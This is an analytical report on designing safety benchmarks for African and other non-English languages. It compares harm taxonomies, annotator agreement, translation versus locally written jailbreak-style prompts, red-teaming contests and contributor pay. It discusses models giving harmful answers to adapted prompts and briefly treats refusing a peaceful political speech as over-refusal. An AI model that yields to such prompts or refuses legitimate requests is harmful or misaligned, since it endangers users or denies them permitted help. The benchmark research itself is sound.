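| Systemic risks, such as sabotage of infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
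| Ethical and moral risk | | Yes |

Nine of the ten categories would have been there without the African sources. The tenth covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, a problem that is not specific to Africa. The consultation therefore changed the list less than one might expect, and AfriGuard's African content is mostly in its scenarios. This may be because broad categories apply in many places. Fraud, for example, is a harm in both Dakar and Denver, but recognising it takes local knowledge. Still, two governance experts are a narrow source for ten languages, and a midwife or a market-women's association might have asked for something that neither expert thought of.

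Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, went further for Indonesia. They took 12 harm types from an existing English list, which other teams had already adapted for Chinese and Arabic, and added seven of their own:

- **Ethnicities and cultural practices**, including ethnic stereotypes and the erasure of cultural heritage.
- **Historical controversies**, where a model presents one contested version of events as settled.
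- **Indonesian entities**, meaning false or private information about the country's people and organisations.
- **Pancasila misinterpretation**, where someone twists the state philosophy to justify violence or discrimination.
- **Regional separatism advocacy**, meaning support for part of the country leaving it.
- **Religions and beliefs**, including insults and the disruption of rituals.
- **Supernatural**, where a model treats supernatural claims as proven science.

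These categories came from "expert discussions" and a reading of earlier research. Azmi and colleagues say little about who the experts were, which matters because the categories are so political.

There is some evidence that local categories reveal failures that other categories miss. According to Mustafa and Wu, ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around ideas such as harmony and benevolence. The rates on two other Chinese benchmarks were 1.6% and 3.1%. But FLAMES also used more deceptive prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the values it tested.

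Even a good list leaves gaps, because contributors tend to write about the topics it includes. Amplify took its health topics from the World Health Organization and other international bodies, and the app showed health workers only health topics. Rashid and colleagues later found that the list had missed much of the role traditional practices play in how people seek care. Adding an "other" box and reading the entries every week would help the list grow while people are still writing.

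### When the majority treats a minority as the harm

Local knowledge seems to improve safety benchmarks, but it becomes a problem when local opinion or the law treats a group's speech or existence as harmful.

During the first phase of Amplify's pilot, in Uganda, some participants worried about repercussions if they wrote queries on sexual orientation. A 2023 Ugandan law punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and the "promotion of homosexuality" with up to 20 years in prison. Rashid and colleagues describe the reluctance as possible "social desirability bias", the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, but that term seems too mild for a fear of reprisal. Whatever the cause, if contributors avoid a subject, the benchmark has few items on it, and a model that treats gay users badly can still score well.

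It would be worse if contributors did write the items but based them on Ugandan law. A harm category for "promoting homosexuality" would reflect local law, and many Ugandans would support it, but a model that explained HIV prevention to a gay man might then score lower on safety.

Builders disagree about whether harm is culturally relative. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) write that "safety is inherently culturally relative", because societies define harm and acceptable behaviour differently. They want regions to have some sovereignty over the rules. Mustafa and Wu accept that people express harm differently in different places, but add that this "does not imply that harm itself is culturally relative".

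IndoSafety's separatism category is a good case on which to test both views. By its definition, a model does harm if it encourages or supports the separation of territory from Indonesia, and it should refuse such requests. Papua has had an independence movement since the 1960s, and Indonesian courts have jailed people for raising its flag. Suppose a tester sends a model these two requests:

1. Write a leaflet urging Papuans to attack settlers from other islands.
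2. Write a speech calling for a peaceful referendum on Papuan independence.

If safety is relative to a culture, the tester needs to know whose culture counts. The model should refuse to write the speech by the national majority's standards, but should write it by the standards of Papuans who want independence. "Regional sovereignty" could mean following either group's standards, and the principle doesn't specify which. In practice, whoever runs the project will choose, and a team based in the capital with a government grant is unlikely to choose the Papuans' standards.

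The design of UbuntuGuard makes the difficulty worse. A guard model receives a written policy and a conversation, and must classify whether the assistant broke the policy. The score measures only how well the guard model applies the rules, so a model that correctly enforced a ban on referendum speeches would get full marks. In this first version, the rules were written by GPT-5, not by people in the regions, from a query and details such as the country and the topic.

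Abdullahi and colleagues fairly object that a single worldwide standard set by one company in California would also reflect a particular culture. They report that models made the most errors on politics (6.5%) and on culture and religion (6.3%), and fewer on education (5.3%), which they attribute to the local judgement that politics and religion require. The gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that explanation, but it is in the expected direction.

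On Mustafa and Wu's view, a model should refuse to write the leaflet but agree to write the speech. The leaflet incites violence, which is harmful in any country, and local speakers are needed to recognise the incitement when it uses a coded word for the settlers. The speech calls for a vote, and writing it hurts nobody, so refusing would be over-refusal. An Indonesian official could reply that people have died because of independence campaigns and that the speech is therefore dangerous by anyone's standard. That may be wrong, but a Papuan can answer it with evidence because it is a claim about consequences. A Papuan could not do that if the official said only "our culture considers this harmful".

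Mustafa and Wu don't apply their own distinction here. They list separatism among the harms that Western categories miss, and they give IndoSafety full marks for its local categories. They give credit to categories for being local without considering who would suffer the harm.

Their view fits manners and religion less well. In PLACES, participants in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, and participants in India objected to one of a monitor lizard inside a house, which is considered a bad omen. Rastogi and colleagues call this "normative dissonance", a mismatch between standard safety guidelines and what a community finds wrong. No universal list of harms would include the lizard. Yet a picture can be tactless without being unsafe, and some objections shouldn't become rules. One participant flagged an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in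 Hyderabad, but if a model refused to draw that, Christians there would also have reason to object. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases.

On balance, Mustafa and Wu's position is the better default for deciding what goes on the list. Local people should propose the categories, since outsiders will miss many of them. But for each category, the builder should be able to explain who gets hurt and how, in terms that someone outside the majority could accept or dispute. The builder should also ask the people the category is about, in our case Papuans, who gets hurt and how. IndoSafety's rule for contested history would work better for the referendum speech. Under that rule, a model's response should state that several interpretations exist and that none is officially settled. A model could treat independence the same way, by setting out the arguments or writing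 the speech as one side's case, and still refuse the leaflet.

### Measuring whether people agree

Once the categories exist, two or more people label the same items, and the builder calculates how often they agree. This is inter-annotator agreement. The plain percentage can mislead, because people who label carelessly still agree quite often by chance, especially when nearly everything is safe. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, corrects for this:

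κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss's kappa measures the same thing for three or more annotators.

Suppose Amina and Joseph each label 100 Swahili messages, and each calls 90 safe and 10 harmful. If they picked at random in those proportions, both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so E is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Now give them a set in which each calls half the messages harmful. They still agree on 90, but E falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80:

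| Set of 100 messages | Both say safe | Both say harmful | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Half harmful | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |

Amina and Joseph agreed on 90% of the messages in the mostly safe set, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them considered harmful.

AraSafe is a real example of a mostly safe set, with about 90% of its prompts safe. Its two annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was safe or harmful. If each labeled about 90% of the prompts safe, kappa is roughly 0.84, which is still good. Mubarak and colleagues also report 82% agreement on the specific category of harm. That figure presumably covers only the harmful prompts, because the annotators must have agreed that at least 86% of all the prompts were safe, which puts their agreement over the whole set above 82%.

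Labels must be applied consistently to mean anything, and a high kappa shows that they were, but consistent labels can still be wrong. HASOC is a series of contests in detecting hate speech. Mustafa and Wu report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.633 for its data in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, and only 0.366 for its English data. The best system also did better in Bodo, with an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.81. So a language with little data can have more consistent labels than English, and careful annotation may make up for some of the shortage.

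These kappa scores don't show that Bodo speakers agree more about hate speech than English speakers do, or that the Bodo labels are more accurate. The two datasets contain different posts, and the Bodo posts were the easiest among the contest's four languages. Kappa also can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share. For example, three annotators from the same town and university can all consider a word harmless that people in the next district find insulting.

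AfriGuard reports an average kappa of 0.985 for labelling prompts safe or unsafe, and a perfect 1.000 for Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Where agreement was low at first, Azime and colleagues told the annotators and asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it also puts pressure on annotators to guess what the others think, so the later kappa no longer measures independent judgement. A builder who does this should also publish the kappa from before the review.

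Annotators can agree on how to label a scenario even when it is unrealistic. The Wolof annotators agreed perfectly, even when choosing among ten categories, but the Wolof scenarios had the lowest plausibility rating, 84.8%, while every other language scored at least 98%.

### When to keep a disagreement

Most teams settle disagreements by majority vote or by having someone senior decide. That is often right, but disagreements can also come from gaps in the guidelines. When two AraSafe annotators labelled a question about how to treat a broken bone, one marked it safe and the other marked it harmful, in the category of non-expert medical advice. Neither was careless. The guidelines presumably didn't define where first aid ends and medical advice begins, and adding a sentence that does would settle this item and every similar one.

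Other disagreements contain information that a majority vote would discard. *Aboki* means "friend" in Hausa but can be an insult in southern Nigeria. If two northern annotators outvoted a southern one, the word would be labeled harmless everywhere. *AfriHate* keeps such disagreements visible by publishing every annotator's label, which is most useful when readers also know where each annotator comes from.

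Majority voting tends to overrule small groups. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the annotators, every item goes to three people at random, and only the minority recognises a particular slur. The slur is labelled "harmful" only if at least two of the three come from the minority, which happens about 3% of the time. Even if the group made up a third of the annotators, that would happen only about 26% of the time. Assigning more annotators to each item in the same proportions lowers the chance further. A builder can avoid this by sending items about a group to annotators from that group, and by reviewing items those annotators agree are harmful even when they are outvoted.

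More information won't resolve political disagreements, so they need a different approach. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) judge each answer from the viewpoints of a government and its opposition. The dataset has 5,799 questions, and 22 native speakers wrote the region-specific ones, on subjects that include repression and freedom of expression. The two verdicts show when only one side would accept an answer, such as one about a banned party. A single label would hide that disagreement, and in many countries it would favour the government. Two viewpoints are still a simplification, since a religious minority may distrust both sides.

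If a benchmark leaves such choices unclear, someone else may make them later. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic models, includes results on this dataset. The models' developers read a sample of answers, decided that the scoring flagged too many harmless ones, and changed one of the scoring questions. They may well have been right, but the change altered the definition of harm in a test of their own models, so readers need the scores under both versions to know how much it improved the results.

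Keeping disagreements makes scoring harder, because an item with no settled answer can't count as a pass or a fail. A workable compromise is to calculate the main score only from items on which the relevant groups agree, and to report the contested items separately, with each group's labels. But not every item that draws dissent should be treated as contested. If the people a message threatens agree that it is a threat, and the only dissent comes from people it doesn't threaten, the item belongs in the main score.

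## Writing the test items: translation, adaptation, local authorship and machine generation

Suppose an English safety benchmark has a prompt that asks for a fake email from an American bank. A team that wants a Swahili version can translate the prompt and keep the American bank, or adapt it so that the message comes from a Kenyan mobile-money company. The team can also ask a Kenyan to write a fraud prompt from scratch, which may cover something the English benchmark leaves out, such as a scam aimed at people waiting for their pensions. Or it can tell a language model to write prompts about fraud in Kenya and get a hundred of them within a few hours.

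Most recent benchmarks combine these methods, often within a single item. For example, a person supplies the idea, a model writes the prompt, a second program translates it, and another person corrects the result. The combination of methods determines how much a benchmark costs and what it is likely to miss.

### Translating English prompts

Translation is cheap, and it keeps the requests the same in every language, which makes scores easier to compare. *TukaBench* machine-translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from the English benchmark JailbreakBench and hired native speakers to correct the output. Each correction took four to six minutes and paid 50 cents, so correcting 100 prompts in one language costs $50 and takes about eight hours.

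Uncorrected translations may be unusable. Ning and colleagues measured this while building LinguaSafe, many of whose items began in English datasets. When a language model translated prompts without further checks, the team found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay one. Its full method has more steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model writes a first draft.
2. A language model grades the draft on points that matter in a safety test, such as whether the harmful intent survived and whether the references suit the country.
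3. If the grade is below a threshold, a model rewrites the draft.
4. Human annotators review the results and correct them further.

This method greatly reduced the error rates, but 12% of Bengali items and 3% of Malay items were still wrong. Some errors distort the score. If a bad translation turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a model that refuses it gets credit for safety it hasn't shown. It is unclear whether the final error rates include the annotators' corrections, so a team that skips those corrections to save money may not get the same result.

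Translation tools may also refuse to translate safety prompts. The *TukaBench* team used Google Translate for six languages but not for Yoruba, because it doesn't reliably keep the accent marks that distinguish many Yoruba words. The big commercial language models often refused to translate harmful prompts, so the team instead used AfriqueQwen-8B, a small open model adapted to African languages.

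Even a perfect translation reflects the English author's world. A model may also refuse a translated prompt because it was trained on the English original or a close copy. JailbreakBench, for example, has been public since 2024, so developers may have used its prompts to train newer models.

### Adapting them

To adapt the same 100 harmful prompts, two native speakers of African languages first rewrote them in English with African places and institutions. Translators then replaced these with equivalents from their own countries where necessary, such as a Kenyan city for a Nigerian one in the Swahili version. This took seven to ten minutes per prompt, nearly twice as long as correcting a plain translation, but the fee was the same.

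Adaptation makes a prompt more believable, but it rarely changes what the prompt is about. *TukaBench* told its translators to keep the underlying request unchanged, which was sensible for a comparison but meant that harms missing from the English list were never added. Changing the names can also produce a prompt about something that doesn't happen locally. For example, a Nigerian pension scam rewritten with a Malawian pension office looks local even if nobody in Malawi has ever tried it.

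Adapting the prompts also makes them less comparable with the originals, which mention few names or places. The adapted versions contain more detail, so if a model does worse on them, the reason could be the African setting or the extra detail.

### Writing prompts from scratch

Authors who write test items from scratch can cover harms missing from English lists. For the largest part of *TukaBench*, data collectors in Nigeria wrote about mob justice, mobile-money fraud and pension scams, among other subjects. The team didn't show them JailbreakBench, so that they wouldn't imitate it.

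The usual weakness is uneven coverage, because people write about what comes to mind. Of the 343 prompts in the final set, 115 concern physical harm and 87 concern fraud, but only 10 concern privacy and 3 economic harm. The overall score therefore mostly reflects results on physical harm and fraud. The team says these harms came up most in local scenarios, and that economic harm was hard to make distinctively African on its budget. That may well be right, but three prompts are too few to support conclusions about economic harm.

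Open calls for prompts also attract many entries that go unused. GSMA and Zindi kept only about one in ten submissions to their African contest, and people or software had to sort through all of them.

A cheaper alternative is to collect text that people have already written. Ning and colleagues took LinguaSafe's native material from forums, social media and other online sources, with help from native speakers, and used two guard models to pick out the harmful text. This saves a lot of reading, but guard models miss more harmful text in languages they handle poorly. A benchmark for those languages should include the harmful text that guard models miss, but text that neither model flagged was unlikely to enter LinguaSafe.

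### Letting a model write them

Azime and colleagues relied heavily on machine generation for AfriGuard because they found few existing collections of scenarios specific to African countries, and other benchmarks for African languages typically have only a few hundred items per language. They also wanted to spare people direct and repeated exposure to disturbing text. A model could write the material for native speakers to check.

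The team tried several models before choosing xAI's Grok 3. Some had too little information about recent events in the countries concerned, and safety training sometimes stopped them from writing about sensitive topics. Grok wrote about 500 scenarios for each language's list of countries. It then wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario, and an answer to each prompt, all in English. Google Translate translated the text into ten African languages, and annotators corrected the translations.

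The argument about exposure is only partly right. Three annotators labelled every prompt, so each still read about 1,000 harmful prompts and had to classify the harm in each one. Thinking up a harmful prompt may well be worse than reading one, but Azime and colleagues report no evidence on this.

Grok's instructions also limited the items to a "low severity" and an "extreme severity" version of each scenario. For a scenario about fake charities, the harmless prompt is a question about how to register an organisation and the harmful one is a request for help with a scam. Few people would confuse the two, which probably helps explain why AfriGuard's annotators agreed almost perfectly on what was safe. Real requests are often less clear, and a model that can tell the extremes apart may still fail on requests that fall between them.

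Generated text can contain factual mistakes that a language expert won't catch. In the charity example, Grok's answer explains Congolese registration law, including the minimum number of founders. The annotators were Kenyans with backgrounds in linguistics and education, who had no particular reason to know that law. The countries listed for a language can also be a poor match for it. The list for Igbo includes Niger, Chad, Cameroon and Benin, although the great majority of Igbo speakers live in Nigeria.

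The annotators' high ratings for the scenarios are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because Azime and colleagues counted any score from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale as "good". A scenario that all three annotators found middling would still have passed. On the other hand, when annotators doubted a scenario because they had never heard of anything like it, the team searched and found Facebook posts and articles about such cases, so a model trained on much of the web can describe a real local scam that three local people don't recognize.

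The more serious problem is that reviewers of model-written drafts are much more likely to catch a false detail than to notice a missing topic. A reviewer may not notice that 500 scenarios contain nothing about the fraud her neighbours talk about, because nobody has asked her what that fraud is. Asking annotators to write 20 scenarios of their own before they see any of the model's would be an easy way to find out what is missing.

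### Who did what in four African benchmarks

Any of the four benchmarks below could be called "community-built". UbuntuGuard, by Abdullahi and colleagues, starts from queries that African professionals wrote for Google's Amplify pilot. Of AfriGuard's 23 authors, 13 list Masakhane as an affiliation. The *TukaBench* team employed native speakers throughout, and GSMA credits its dataset to "the Zindi community". The table traces the items stage by stage, which is more useful than the label. Its *TukaBench* column covers only the locally written prompts.

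| Stage | UbuntuGuard | AfriGuard | TukaBench | GSMA and Zindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | African professionals | Grok 3, from a list of countries and harm categories | Data collectors in Nigeria | Contestants |
| First draft | GPT-5 (rules), Llama and Qwen (dialogues), in English | Grok 3, in English | The same collectors, in English | Contestants, in an African language and English |
| Selection | Automatic checks of format and translation quality | Native speakers' ratings of the scenarios | GPT-5.2, which removed prompts it refused too easily | Removal of duplicates, model judges, retests on the target models |
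| African-language text | Google Translate | Google Translate, then native speakers | Google Translate or AfriqueQwen, then native speakers | Contestants |
| Labels | The instructions given to Llama and Qwen | Native speakers, by majority vote | The research team | Contestants, then model judges |
| Speakers who checked the text | Four volunteers, 20 samples each | Paid annotators | Paid translators | None described |
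| Size | 2,307 test items in 10 languages | About 2,000 prompts in each of 10 languages | 343 prompts in each of 7 languages | 4,216 entries in 18 languages |

UbuntuGuard's test items went through the most machine steps. A professional in Nigeria, for example, might have written a query about whether young smokers are immune to disease. GPT-5 turned such a query into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Llama and Qwen then wrote two versions of a conversation, one where the assistant follows the rules and one where it breaks at least one. Google Translate produced the African-language text. The "pass" or "fail" label records which version the model was told to write, so it is correct only if the model followed that instruction.

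The four volunteers read 80 samples in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. No native speaker checked the other six languages in the final benchmark, and the team dropped an eleventh, Tumbuka, because the translations were so poor. Abdullahi and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that the text may contain quirks of the models that generated it.

One such quirk would be an advantage for Llama and Qwen models, which were also tested. There is little sign of this. In English, the best Llama and Qwen models had F1 scores of 98.5% and 98.6%, and the best DeepSeek and OpenAI models had 98.4% and 98.5%. However, scores this close to perfect suggest that the English conversations are too easy for the test to distinguish between good models, perhaps because a model told to break a rule usually breaks it obviously.

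AfriGuard's native speakers checked everything but wrote almost none of the first drafts. In the contest, the contestants supplied all the text, but neither GSMA nor Zindi describes a stage at which a speaker of the language read it.

*TukaBench* has the largest documented share of human work, since people wrote the first drafts and corrected the translations. But a single translator handled 293 of the 343 prompts in each language. The lead author then checked the local details by using Google to translate the prompts back into English. This can catch a city that should have been changed, but not a sentence that an Amharic speaker would never type.

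Native-authored items, which a speaker first wrote in the target language, are also hard to find. UbuntuGuard, AfriGuard and the local part of TukaBench all began in English. TukaBench's Amharic prompts started as English sentences written by people in Nigeria, though Amharic is spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Starting in English tends to exclude harms that depend on the target language itself, such as insults with a double meaning or proverbs used as threats.

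### How the contest filtered its entries

The contest is the most likely place to find native-authored items, but their number is unknown. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required each entry to contain a prompt in the original language, an English version, the target model's response, and labels for the kind of risk and attack. One contestant wrote on the forum that he had translated his English text from a prompt in a local language. But Zindi let anyone enter, set no language test and allowed openly available pretrained models, so others could have written prompts in English and had a model translate them. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* praises benchmarks "written by native speakers", but the contest rules didn't require contestants to be native speakers.

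The number of languages is also easy to misread. The eight in that headline are the largest groups and make up 95% of the benchmark. The other ten languages and any remaining mixed-language entries total about 210 items, too few to say much about any one of them.

Which submissions survived depended heavily on the scoring. Early in the contest, one participant reported that made-up model responses had passed the automatic scorer. Others complained of losing points for grammar, formatting or special characters even when the model had really failed. The organisers announced stricter checks in meganomaly's *Scoring Update* (2026), four days after the contest began, and rescored every submission.

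The same organiser describes the final process in *Final Scores Are Live* (2026). Software removed invalid entries and near-duplicates. Two language models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, then marked each remaining entry out of 20, and Claude Sonnet decided when they disagreed. Finally, the organisers reran each prompt on the target models and kept it only if it reliably produced the harmful behaviour. The entries they kept came from 307 contestants.

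The retest should filter out made-up responses, which is a strength. But it also made the selection of prompts depend on the target models, which were mostly small systems built for African languages. The one for Zulu and Afrikaans has 0.4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of what a commercial chatbot has. A prompt that reliably works on such a model may fail on a bigger one. The retest would also have excluded a realistic Zulu prompt that the small model failed to understand, even if a better model would have complied with it.

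The use of model judges is also a concern because they scored entries on cultural specificity. A model that processes Hausa poorly might easily misclassify a local reference as nonsense, and nobody has published a comparison of the judges' scores with those of Hausa speakers. If native speakers read a few hundred of the roughly 38,000 rejected entries, the organisers could see whether the judges had removed the most local material.

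Even specialists in this small field can confuse who wrote which parts of a benchmark. People wrote UbuntuGuard's original queries, GPT-5 wrote the rules, and other models wrote the conversations. *TukaBench* instead describes it as a set of prompts that GPT-5 generated and people verified. A ministry is unlikely to work out who wrote what from the abstracts.

### Do local prompts find more failures?

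Writing or adapting prompts locally costs more than translating them, so it matters whether they reveal more. *TukaBench* offers a rare comparison, because its team ran the same models on all three kinds of prompt. These are the harmful-answer rates, in percent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Model and language | Translated | Adapted | Locally written |
|---|---|---|---|
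| GPT-5.2, all eight languages | 2.6 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2, English only | 1.0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.2, seven African languages | 2.9 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all eight languages | 4.1 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, English only | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, seven African languages | 4.4 | 7.9 | 12.2 |

In the English rows, "translated" means the original JailbreakBench prompts. The published averages include English, and the African rows leave it out.

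Both models gave harmful answers at least three times as often to the locally written prompts as to the translated ones. *TukaBench* attributes the difference to the local prompts' cultural grounding (their African names, institutions and situations). It concludes that translated benchmarks underestimate the risk.

That conclusion is plausible, but the African languages can't be the main cause of the increase, because it also appears in English. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.0% to 19.8% in English, more than it rose in the African languages. Its rate on the local prompts was also higher in English than in any of the seven African languages.

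The other models show the same thing even more clearly. Nine models have results for all three kinds of prompt, and for eight of them the rise from the translated to the local prompts is larger in English than in the African languages on average. GPT-5.2 is the exception, by a small margin. DeepSeek-3.2 gave no harmful answers at all to the English originals, but its rate was 22.2% on the local prompts in English. In the African languages, it was at about 20% whichever kind of prompt the team used. Simply translating the old prompts was enough to expose DeepSeek's weakness, whereas for Claude Opus 4.8 the content made most of the difference. (Models also misunderstand more prompts in African languages, which holds down the number of harmful answers there.)

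It is harder to say what about the content matters. Some of the increase may come from how the team selected the local prompts. They removed those that GPT-5.2 "trivially refused", so the remaining set was bound to be harder, at least for GPT-5.2. The filter can't have been very strict, because GPT-5.2 still refused 83% of the remaining prompts in English and had the lowest harmful-answer rate of the nine models on them. But *TukaBench* doesn't report how many prompts the filter removed, so readers can't estimate its effect. The mix of subjects also differs. Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of the local set but only a fifth of JailbreakBench, which divides its prompts equally among ten categories.

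The adapted prompts avoid both problems because nobody filtered them with GPT-5.2 and they make the same 100 requests as the originals. Even so, the rates in English rose from 1.0% to 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 2.0% to 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each percentage point is only one prompt, but the rates also rose for seven other models, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adding African detail to an English prompt does seem to make models less safe. Perhaps they have learned to associate danger with Western examples. Or perhaps any extra detail would have had the same effect, or any rewording that made a well-known test prompt look unfamiliar. Rewriting the same 100 prompts with equally specific details from Ohio, as a control, could distinguish these explanations. If the rates rise just as much, the problem is an overused benchmark and has little to do with the African setting.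 If they stay low, *TukaBench*'s explanation becomes much stronger.

For now, the comparison is a good reason not to rely on translated prompts alone. It is weaker evidence for native authorship, because none of the three kinds of prompt was first written in an African language. The locally written prompts also found failures in GPT-5.2 only slightly more often than the adapted ones (12.2% versus 10.9%), despite the filter. A team that can't afford original writing may get much of the benefit from careful adaptation.

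### Choosing a mixture and recording it

A team with money for 400 prompts in one language could translate 100 from an established benchmark, so that outsiders can compare results, and pay speakers to write the other 300 directly in the language. It should set a minimum for each harm category, because otherwise a category such as economic harm could end up with only three prompts. It should then translate the new prompts into English and run both versions, so that it can tell whether a model fails because of the language or the subject. Many people who speak an African language also use chatbots in English, so the English results are useful in themselves.

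Machine drafts are most useful for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because gaps in local knowledge do less damage there. But AfriGuard's concern for its annotators is a reason to have a model write the worst material too. For a category such as sexual violence, protecting annotators should probably take priority, with a model writing the drafts and a trained specialist correcting them.

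Whatever the mixture, each item needs its own provenance record, because a general description in the paper isn't enough. The record should show who had the idea, who or what wrote the first draft and in which language, which model filtered it, and who corrected and labelled it. *TukaBench* documents its methods better than most, but its main text says that the harmless prompts kept their Western setting, while its instructions to annotators list them among the prompts to adapt. An extra column in the dataset, with each prompt marked "adapted" or "not adapted", would show which prompts were changed.

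## Paying and protecting contributors

People who write, translate and label test items may spend weeks reading threats, slurs and requests for help with fraud. Some earn more than $50 an hour and others earn nothing. Their pay seems to depend mostly on who hires them and where they live, and very little on how unpleasant the material is.

### What people earn

Microsoft's *RTP-LX* paid professionals by the hour. Translators earned $19 to $54, depending on country and seniority, and the people who labelled the text earned $10 to $46.50. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers seven Southeast Asian languages, paid 50 students a flat $18 an hour. It also paid applicants who failed the trial round for their work in it, and other teams should do the same.

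*TukaBench* paid workers 50 cents for each corrected translation, 40 cents for each prompt that mixed an African language with English, and 20 cents for each model answer they scored. The workers agreed to these rates, but paying per item penalises careful work. A translator who looks up the right name for a Malawian pension office, for example, earns less per hour than one who guesses.

For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, nine annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria earned their institution's day rate for short-term consultants in each country. The hourly figures below assume an eight-hour day for *GENDIS* and use *TukaBench*'s reported time per prompt.

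| Project and task | Pay | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *RTP-LX*, translating | By the hour | $19–54 |
| *RTP-LX*, labelling | By the hour | $10–46.50 |
| *SEA-SafeguardBench*, labelling and translating | By the hour | $18 |
| *TukaBench*, correcting a translation | $0.50 each | $5.00–7.50 |
| *TukaBench*, adapting a prompt | $0.50 each | $3.00–4.30 |
| *GENDIS*, Kenya | $10.47–13.92 a day | $1.31–1.74 |
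| *GENDIS*, Nigeria | $8.60 a day | $1.08 |
| *GENDIS*, India | $4.40 a day | $0.55 |

Contributors who read abusive content don't seem to earn more than those who work with ordinary material. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a speech benchmark in African languages, paid bilingual speakers $10 to $50 an hour to transcribe ordinary recordings.

The Kenyan rate for *GENDIS* is close to one that caused a scandal in January 2023, when Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI was paying their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour. A team that hires through a company should therefore ask how much the workers receive as well as how much the company charges.

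The *GENDIS* team published its rates and argued that other teams should do the same instead of only stating that they paid people. Azime and colleagues write that AfriGuard paid more than the average daily wage in each country, and elsewhere that it met "international wage standards", but they give no figures. The second phrase may come from a different project, because the same passage describes training in fact-checking, and *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, credits the same people for Amharic, Twi and Hausa.

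There is little pressure to be more specific about pay. Mustafa and Wu scored benchmarks on nine dimensions, none of which concerns pay, so a team could get full marks without paying its contributors.

### Prizes, credit and unpaid work

Zindi offered $5,000 in prizes for its African safety contest: $2,000, $1,300, $800, $500 and $400. Five individual winners would be 1.6% of the 320 participants. Teams could have up to four members, so at most 20 people, or about 6%, could have shared the money. Zindi paid team prizes to the leader, and the rules don't cover how the leader had to divide them. Winners had to pay any taxes, and Zindi deducted international transfer fees from prizes of $500 or more.

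By meganomaly's count of the entries, the prize fund comes to about 12 cents per attack submitted, or $1.19 per attack accepted into the benchmark. At least 287 of the 307 people whose work is in the benchmark won nothing. GSMA's announcement of the result doesn't mention the prizes. A contest is a fair way to find unusual attacks if people enjoy the challenge and know the odds, but a poor substitute for wages when a team needs steady work in a particular language.

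Credit costs nothing and can help someone's career. Masakhane gave its volunteers authorship and taught them to train models, which is worth more to a student than a few dollars. Azime and colleagues thank AfriGuard's 30 annotators by name but don't list them as authors. In safety work, being named can also put someone at risk. An annotator in a country that punishes "promotion of homosexuality" may not want readers to know that she labelled prompts about gay people. The *GENDIS* team described its annotators only as country groups because, with three people in each, individual details could have identified them. A team can ask each person whether they want to be an author, be thanked by name or stay anonymous.

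Unpaid work is easiest to defend when the job is small. UbuntuGuard's four volunteers each checked only 20 translations, but Abdullahi and colleagues used their judgements to set the quality threshold for all the languages. If each translation took ten minutes to check, paying the volunteers at *RTP-LX*'s lowest translation rate would have cost about $250 in total. Relying on volunteers also limits a project to people who can afford to work for free.

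### A budget for one language

Suppose a team has 2,000 prompts that a program has translated into Swahili, and three people label each one as safe or harmful. At one minute a label, this takes 100 hours and costs $1,000 to $4,650 at the rates *RTP-LX* paid for labelling. The rest of the work costs considerably more:

| Task | Assumptions | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the translations | 5 minutes per prompt | 167 | $3,170–9,000 |
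| Labelling the prompts | 3 people, 1 minute per label | 100 | $1,000–4,650 |
| Scoring models' answers | 500 answers, 3 people, 2 minutes each | 50 | $500–2,330 |
| Training and a trial round | 3 people, 8 hours each | 24 | $240–1,120 |
| Coordination | 1 person, 2 weeks | 80 | $1,520–4,320 |
| Total | | 421 | $6,430–21,420 |

The budget uses *RTP-LX*'s translation rates for the corrections and the coordinator, and its labelling rates for everything else. Five minutes per correction is the middle of *TukaBench*'s range. The other times are guesses that a pilot of 50 prompts would improve. Labelling, the cost people usually think of first, is less than a quarter of the total.

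Two choices could change the total a lot. If speakers wrote the prompts, at perhaps 15 minutes each, the writing would take 500 hours and cost $9,500 to $27,000, but there would be no translations to correct. If people scored every answer from five models, instead of scoring a sample of 500 and leaving the rest to a model judge, the scoring would take 1,000 hours and cost $10,000 to $46,500.

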